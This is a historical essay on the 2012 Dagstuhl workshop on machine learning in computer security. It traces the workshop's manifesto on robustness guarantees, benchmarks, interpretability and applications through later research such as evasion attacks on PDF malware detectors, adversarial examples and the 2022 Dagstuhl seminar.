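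A security benchmark therefore needs an attack procedure that accounts for the defence and a stated limit on what the attacker may do. Even then, a failed attack is weak evidence of security, since a better attack might have succeeded. Evaluation remained a weak point long after the workshop. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reports widespread pitfalls in 30 papers from leading security conferences. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues partly blamed non-rigorous evaluations for slow progress even on simple problems.

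### What a provable guarantee says

The manifesto's abstract puts particular weight on new formal approaches with provable guarantees. A proof covers every attack within its stated limits, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The simplest example is a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x + b and answers "harmful" if the score is positive and "harmless" if it is negative. The boundary between the two answers is where the score is 0, and the distance from an input *x* to that boundary is

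|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.

If *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −5 and the input is *x* = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The length of *w* is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 20/5 = 4. No change shorter than 4 can alter the answer, because a change of length *r* lowers the score by at most 5*r*, and it reaches that maximum only when it points directly against *w*. The attacker's best move of length 4 leads from (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 0.

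This also solves the inner maximum in the min-max formula. If the attacker can make any change of length up to 1, the worst possible score for this input is 20 − 5 = 15. For changes of length up to 3, it is 20 − 15 = 5. A designer can train the model on these worst-case scores without simulating any attacks.

The guarantee depends on how one measures a change. Suppose an attacker may change each of the two features by up to 3. Subtracting 3 from both gives the input (0, 1), with a score of −1, which flips the answer. The length of this change is about 4.24, so it does not contradict the guarantee, but a designer who read "4" as safety against changes of up to 3 per feature would be wrong. The proof also assumes that *w* and *b* stay fixed, so it offers no protection against poisoning. It also does not show that the original answer was correct. Models with curved boundaries usually have no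 such simple formula for the distance, which makes comparable guarantees much harder to obtain.

The manifesto's keywords include two other areas of theory that can provide guarantees. One is robust statistics, which studies estimates that a few false data points cannot move very far. For example, the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and a median of 3. If an attacker replaces the 5 with 1,000, the mean rises to 202 but the median stays at 3. A detector that learns normal traffic from medians is therefore harder to poison than one that uses means, at least while the attacker controls less than half of the data.

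Online learning with experts makes a sequence of predictions without assuming that the data are stationary. In a standard method, the learner consults several predictors, called experts, and follows the weighted majority. The experts start with equal weight, and an expert's weight is halved whenever it makes a mistake. Every time the learner is wrong, experts with at least half of the total weight were wrong too, so the total falls by at least a quarter. With *N* experts, the best of which makes *m* mistakes, the learner therefore makes at most (*m* + log₂ *N*) / log₂(4/3) mistakes. If there are 8 experts and the best makes 10 mistakes, the learner makes at most 31, even if an adversary chooses every example. The bound is of little use if the adversary can fool all the experts at once.

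### Applications outside security

The manifesto's third group consists of applications that people did not usually consider part of computer security. The abstract gives six examples: social media spam, plagiarism detection, authorship identification, copyright enforcement, computer vision (particularly biometrics, the recognition of people from physical traits) and sentiment analysis, which estimates the opinions in a text.

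Social media spam is similar to email spam, which the field had already studied, and a plagiarist who replaces words with synonyms is acting much like a spammer who disguises a message. Someone uploading a pirated film might mirror the picture so that an automatic check fails to match it. In biometrics, an impostor may need to pass as one particular person, which is harder than avoiding recognition. A company can manipulate sentiment analysis by posting hundreds of fake reviews that are each unremarkable but together shift the overall result.

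These cases make it harder to say which changes to allow in the min-max formula. Mirroring a film barely affects a viewer's enjoyment but changes a large share of the pixel values, so a guarantee against small pixel changes would not cover it. Authorship identification also raises a question about the security objective, because the person trying to evade it may be a fraudster or a whistleblower with good reason to stay anonymous. A method that an investigator considers secure is a threat to the whistleblower.

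### What had changed since 2008

Four of the people at Dagstuhl, Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar, had earlier helped write a position paper on open problems for the first AISec (dblp, *1st AISecCCS 2008*, 2008). All but Rubinstein also co-wrote the manifesto. The earlier paper, *Open problems in the security of learning* (Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues, 2008), lists three proposed directions in its abstract: finding bounds on an adversary's influence, working out how much different kinds of information and influence are worth to an attacker, and developing techniques for secure learning.

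All three problems recur in the Dagstuhl material. The bounds of 2008 were meant to establish what an attacker can and cannot do to a learning system, and the guarantees requested in 2013 would do the same for particular methods. The organizers still described research on such guarantees as limited, so five years had not brought the progress that the Berkeley group wanted. The question of what an attacker's knowledge and influence are worth became how to represent the adversary in a learning framework, which researchers could now ask more precisely because Brückner and Scheffer had published their work on prediction games between 2009 and 2012. The general request for secure techniques also remained. Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar made another list in *Adversarial Machine Learning Challenges*, a chapter of their 2019 book, and wrote that research had only begun to address the field's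 obstacles.

The clearest addition is the concern with practitioners. The 2008 abstract describes security as a contest between a learner and an attacker, and does not mention the analyst who has to act on the results. It also leaves out interpretability, benchmarks and applications such as plagiarism detection. Some of these ideas were older than the manifesto, and Rieck had already discussed the role of the human analyst in a 2011 talk, but the Berkeley group had not included them in its summary of its research directions. This is probably because the 2008 paper came from one research group, while the Dagstuhl organizers also invited people from forensics, industry and government.

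The talks covered privacy, according to the workshop report's abstract, but the manifesto's abstract does not include it among the priorities.

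## Did the workshop and its manifesto shape later research agendas?

If the workshop influenced later research, the evidence should appear in citations of the manifesto, in the participants' later work, or in questions raised again at other meetings. A citation proves that a writer knew of the manifesto, but the writer may have mentioned it only as part of the field's history. Participants might have done the same research without going to Dagstuhl. Recurring questions are the weakest evidence, because anyone who uses machine learning against an adversary will run into many of them.

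### Citations of the manifesto

Biggio and Roli argue that adversarial machine learning predates 2014, when attacks on deep networks became famous. As evidence, they list the 2007 NIPS workshop, the journal issue that followed it, the Dagstuhl workshop and, "most importantly", AISec. They date the Dagstuhl workshop to 2013, the year the manifesto came out.

Biggio and Roli also cite the manifesto as a source in two lists of defences. One list covers responses to past attacks, such as retraining often and checking a classifier's decisions. The other covers ways to keep information from an attacker, such as collecting training data at varying times and places. But when they call for better ways to interpret learning systems, which was a priority at Dagstuhl, they cite other work. Roli co-wrote the manifesto and Biggio attended the workshop, so these citations are weak evidence of the manifesto's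 reach outside the group.

In *SoK* (2016), Jiang, Nagra and Ahammad survey research on machine learning in security from 2008 to early 2016. They worked at the company Instart Logic and had not been at Dagstuhl. Their timeline of 12 milestones includes the manifesto, the first AISec and the Berkeley group's 2011 survey. They credit the manifesto with describing the state of the field and looking ahead, but object that most of the literature it lists dates from before 2008.

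Their recommendations resemble the manifesto's. They wanted more research on game-theoretic learning and on systems in which people give feedback on a model's decisions, but they cite the 2011 survey in support of this, not the manifesto.

Their counts suggest that few researchers had taken up either subject. In more than three quarters of the papers they classified, the attacker did not try to avoid detection. Only three papers used game theory, and only two considered an attacker who also tried to poison or mislead the learning system. The sample mixes papers from before and after the workshop, so it cannot show a trend, but it provides no evidence that the manifesto had redirected research at the leading security conferences.

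*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2019 book by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, gives the most direct credit and lists the manifesto among its references. In the acknowledgments, Joseph and colleagues thank the many people they had "fruitful discussions" with at the Dagstuhl workshop, at AISec and elsewhere. They also thank six other Dagstuhl participants by name. All four authors attended the workshop, and three co-wrote the manifesto.

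Even so, the book follows the Berkeley group's own research more closely than the manifesto. Its case studies are the attacks on SpamBayes and on the network traffic monitor, and it has a full chapter on privacy, which the manifesto's abstract does not mention. None of the book's chapter or section titles mentions interpretability, benchmarks or human operators.

### The 2013 evasion paper

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted online in 2017) is the strongest candidate for a research result of the workshop. Eight researchers presented it in Prague in September 2013, a year after Dagstuhl. Six of them had been at the workshop: Biggio, Giacinto, Laskov, Nelson, Roli and Šrndić.

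It grew out of a puzzling result that Šrndić and Laskov had published the same year. They had built a detector for malicious PDF files and then tried to evade it. Against a support vector machine with a curved boundary, their most aggressive attack worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the curved boundary protected the detector by hiding which features mattered.

Biggio and Roli recall reading this and wondering what would happen if someone designed an attack for a curved boundary. The gradient of a classifier's score with respect to the input features gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. Anyone who knows the model can calculate this direction, even for a curved classifier, where it varies from point to point instead of being fixed by the weights as in a linear one. The 2013 method uses the gradient to maximize the model's confidence in the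 wrong answer while keeping the total change to the input within a set limit.

The researchers tested the method on PDF malware detectors, with a simulated attacker who could add content to a file but not remove any. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear support vector machine, and the experiments were the first to show that nonlinear malware detectors were also vulnerable. An attacker without the real model could use a substitute trained on similar data, because files altered to fool the substitute were likely to fool the real detector too. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used the method to show that their earlier explanation had been wrong.

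Biggio and Roli trace the idea to the PDF result and do not mention Dagstuhl in this account. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had also been writing papers together since 2011, so the Cagliari and Tübingen groups had already met before the workshop. The week at Dagstuhl may have helped widen the collaboration, but that is a guess.

The Dagstuhl workshop's network is easier to see in June 2014, when ICML, a leading machine learning conference, hosted its first workshop on learning, security and privacy in Beijing. Joseph and colleagues list five editors for the ICML workshop's proceedings, four of whom (Dimitrakakis, Laskov, Lowd and Rubinstein) had been at Dagstuhl. The ICML workshop took the subject to machine learning researchers, one of the two communities the Dagstuhl organizers wanted to bring together. According to Jiang and colleagues, ICML had not held a second such workshop by 2016.

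### The same weakness in deep networks

Three months after the Prague conference, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a change too small for a person to see could make a deep network misclassify an image. The paper called the altered images "adversarial examples". Networks with a different number of layers or different training images also misclassified many of them.

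According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks had learned, not to study security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its classification. They expected an obvious change, such as a different background or object shape, and were surprised to find that it was almost invisible.

The 2013 evasion paper examined how badly a model could fail when the attacker may change the input by up to a given amount. Biggio and Roli consider this the better question for testing security, because a tester can raise the limit step by step and plot the results. Suppose one detector catches 98% of malware when nobody attacks it and 30% when the attacker may add ten keywords. Another catches 95% and 80%. The first scores higher on an ordinary accuracy test, but the second is safer. In 2014 Biggio, Fumera and Roli, who had all been at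 Dagstuhl, set out a framework for such evaluations, which was a step towards the security benchmarks that workshop participants had asked for.

Most later researchers started from deep networks instead. Biggio and Roli mention more than 150 papers in two years, and complain that many writers treated 2014 as the beginning of the field. Some of these researchers reinvented older methods. A defence called distillation, published in 2016, made useful gradients harder for attackers to find. Four of its five inventors helped defeat it in 2017 by attacking a substitute model, a method already used in the 2013 evasion paper.

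Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history, since it establishes that their own work came first. However, Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Szegedy, gave them feedback on their timeline and has said publicly that the two discoveries started from different premises.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still follows the usual dating. It credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing such perturbations, and the attacks and defences listed in its introduction all date from 2014 or later. The credit is fair for tiny changes to images. But researchers in this much larger field would probably have had less to rediscover if the manifesto had set their agenda.

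### The questions of 2012, ten years later

In July 2022 Biggio, Laskov and Rieck returned to Dagstuhl to run a seminar on the security of machine learning with Nicholas Carlini of Google. Mitrokotsa and Šrndić returned too, so five of the 24 participants had also attended the 2012 workshop. Schloss Dagstuhl lists the seminar's four themes as attacks, defences, the foundations of secure learning, and explainability. Most of the manifesto's subjects came up again in some form.

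| Subject | 2012 workshop and manifesto | 2022 seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | Few learning methods come with proofs of robustness | Most defences are heuristic; what guarantees can theory offer? |
| Security objective | Define what "secure" means for a learning system | Can researchers formalize "adversarial robustness"? |
| Interpretability | Practitioners need it before they will trust detectors | Can anyone trust the interpretations? |
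| Benchmarks | The field needs them | The ones in use are far from real systems |
| Applications | Plagiarism detection, biometrics and others | Where will attacks appear, apart from images? |

The organizers' suggestions for working groups were even closer, and largely matched the topics of the three working groups in 2012. The suggestions included theoretical foundations, the conditions under which practitioners would accept machine learning in security operations, and uses of secure learning outside security.

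The organizers' overview does not mention the earlier workshop, and deep learning had given the whole field new reasons to ask about guarantees and explanations. Three organizers had attended in 2012, so the resemblance probably comes more from their lasting interests than from the manifesto.

### Guarantees

Biggio and Roli describe a useful result that predates the manifesto. In 2009, Huan Xu and colleagues proved that training a linear support vector machine against the worst change within a limit amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The right penalty depends on what the attacker can do. For the earlier classifier with weights 3 and 4, a change of length 1 can lower the score by at most 5, the length of the weight vector. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to 1 can lower it by 3 + 4 = 7. The designer should therefore penalize the length of the weight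 vector in the first case and the sum of the weights' absolute values in the second. Later researchers extended the approach to nonlinear classifiers.

Work on game theory, which the Dagstuhl participants had hoped would provide guarantees, also developed further. In 2013 Brückner, Scheffer and two colleagues published a game in which the learner is uncertain about the adversary. Biggio and Roli still doubted that real attackers pursue the goals assumed in such games, and suggested checking the models against observed attacks. They also pointed out that simulating enough attacks can require too much computation for large data sets with many features.

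According to Schloss Dagstuhl, most defences in 2022 still lacked formal guarantees about how they would perform in real use. Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor told the seminar that many defences had seemed to work only because they were tested with faulty attacks. More rigorous tests then broke these defences. Methods that check every possible input remained hard to scale to modern deep networks.

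A proof can also fail in practice if the computer's arithmetic differs from the arithmetic the proof assumes. Rubinstein and colleagues exploited this in their 2024 AISec paper. Biggio and Roli note that no proof about a classifier can help once an attacker has made the features of a harmful item indistinguishable from those of a harmless one. The designer then needs better features. According to the title of the 2026 paper on convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, most of them still have the weakness that Szegedy and colleagues found.

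### Benchmarks and real attackers

The manifesto's organizers wanted benchmarks, but by 2022 some researchers thought the field relied too heavily on existing ones. A working group at the seminar complained that most experiments used standard image collections such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The 2013 evasion paper had also used MNIST. Many papers covered attacks on image recognition, but few covered areas that might attract more attackers, such as finance.

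The group blamed this partly on incentives. Companies rarely open their systems to researchers, and testing a system without permission can lead to legal trouble. The owner may also update the system before the experiment is finished. The reward is small too, and the group cited four papers on attacks against real systems, each of which had fewer than 60 citations by July 2022. Giovanni Apruzzese described a paper of his that leading security conferences had rejected four times. Each time, one complaint was that details about the data sets were missing, although they were in the appendix.

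Another group, which included Laskov and Carlini, discussed how to measure the effort an attack requires. In practice, a defender may only need to make success take too much effort, rather than stop an attacker who has unlimited time and full knowledge of the model. The group found no measure that suits every case, but agreed that the number of queries an attacker needs would be useful in most. Lowd and Meek had analysed spam filters in much the same way in 2005.

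Researchers who attended the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar also wrote two broader critiques of research practice. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, the review that found widespread pitfalls in 30 security papers, appeared before the seminar. S2Lab, a research group at King's College London, lists eight authors for the paper, including Rieck and Fabio Pierazzi, who both attended the seminar. Only Rieck had also attended the 2012 workshop.

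The position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has a clearer link to the seminar. Schloss Dagstuhl lists it among the seminar's impacts, and all five people who wrote the first version had attended. As the title suggests, it questions how closely gradient-based attacks, like the one in the 2013 evasion paper, resemble what real attackers do. None of the five had been at the 2012 workshop. Schloss Dagstuhl lists no impacts for that workshop, but it may not have kept such lists at the time.

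Kathrin Grosse told the seminar that interviews with 15 industry practitioners and a survey of 139 had revealed cases of poisoning and evasion attacks on deployed systems, though neither type seemed frequent.

### Explanations that an attacker can manipulate

In 2012 the participants saw interpretability mainly as a way to make practitioners trust learned detectors. Ten years later there were many methods for explaining a model's answer, usually by marking the parts of the input that mattered most. Rieck warned the seminar that these methods could make matters worse. Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same answer. Some produce plausible explanations even for a model with random weights, so those explanations can't describe anything the model has learned. An attacker can also manipulate the explanation along with the answer to mislead the analyst.

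A working group that included Rieck and Pierazzi added that explanations are harder to judge in security than in image recognition. People can see whether a method has marked the right part of a photograph, but an analyst can learn little about what a program does from a list of its important bytes.

The group proposed six requirements for explanation methods in security. One is that a method should always give the same explanation for the same input and model, which methods based on random sampling do not. Another is that explanations of an untrained model should show no clear pattern. The group also wanted the explanation to change by about as much as the model's output does. An attacker who flips the model's answer with a tiny change to the input would then also cause a large change in the explanation, which an analyst could notice.
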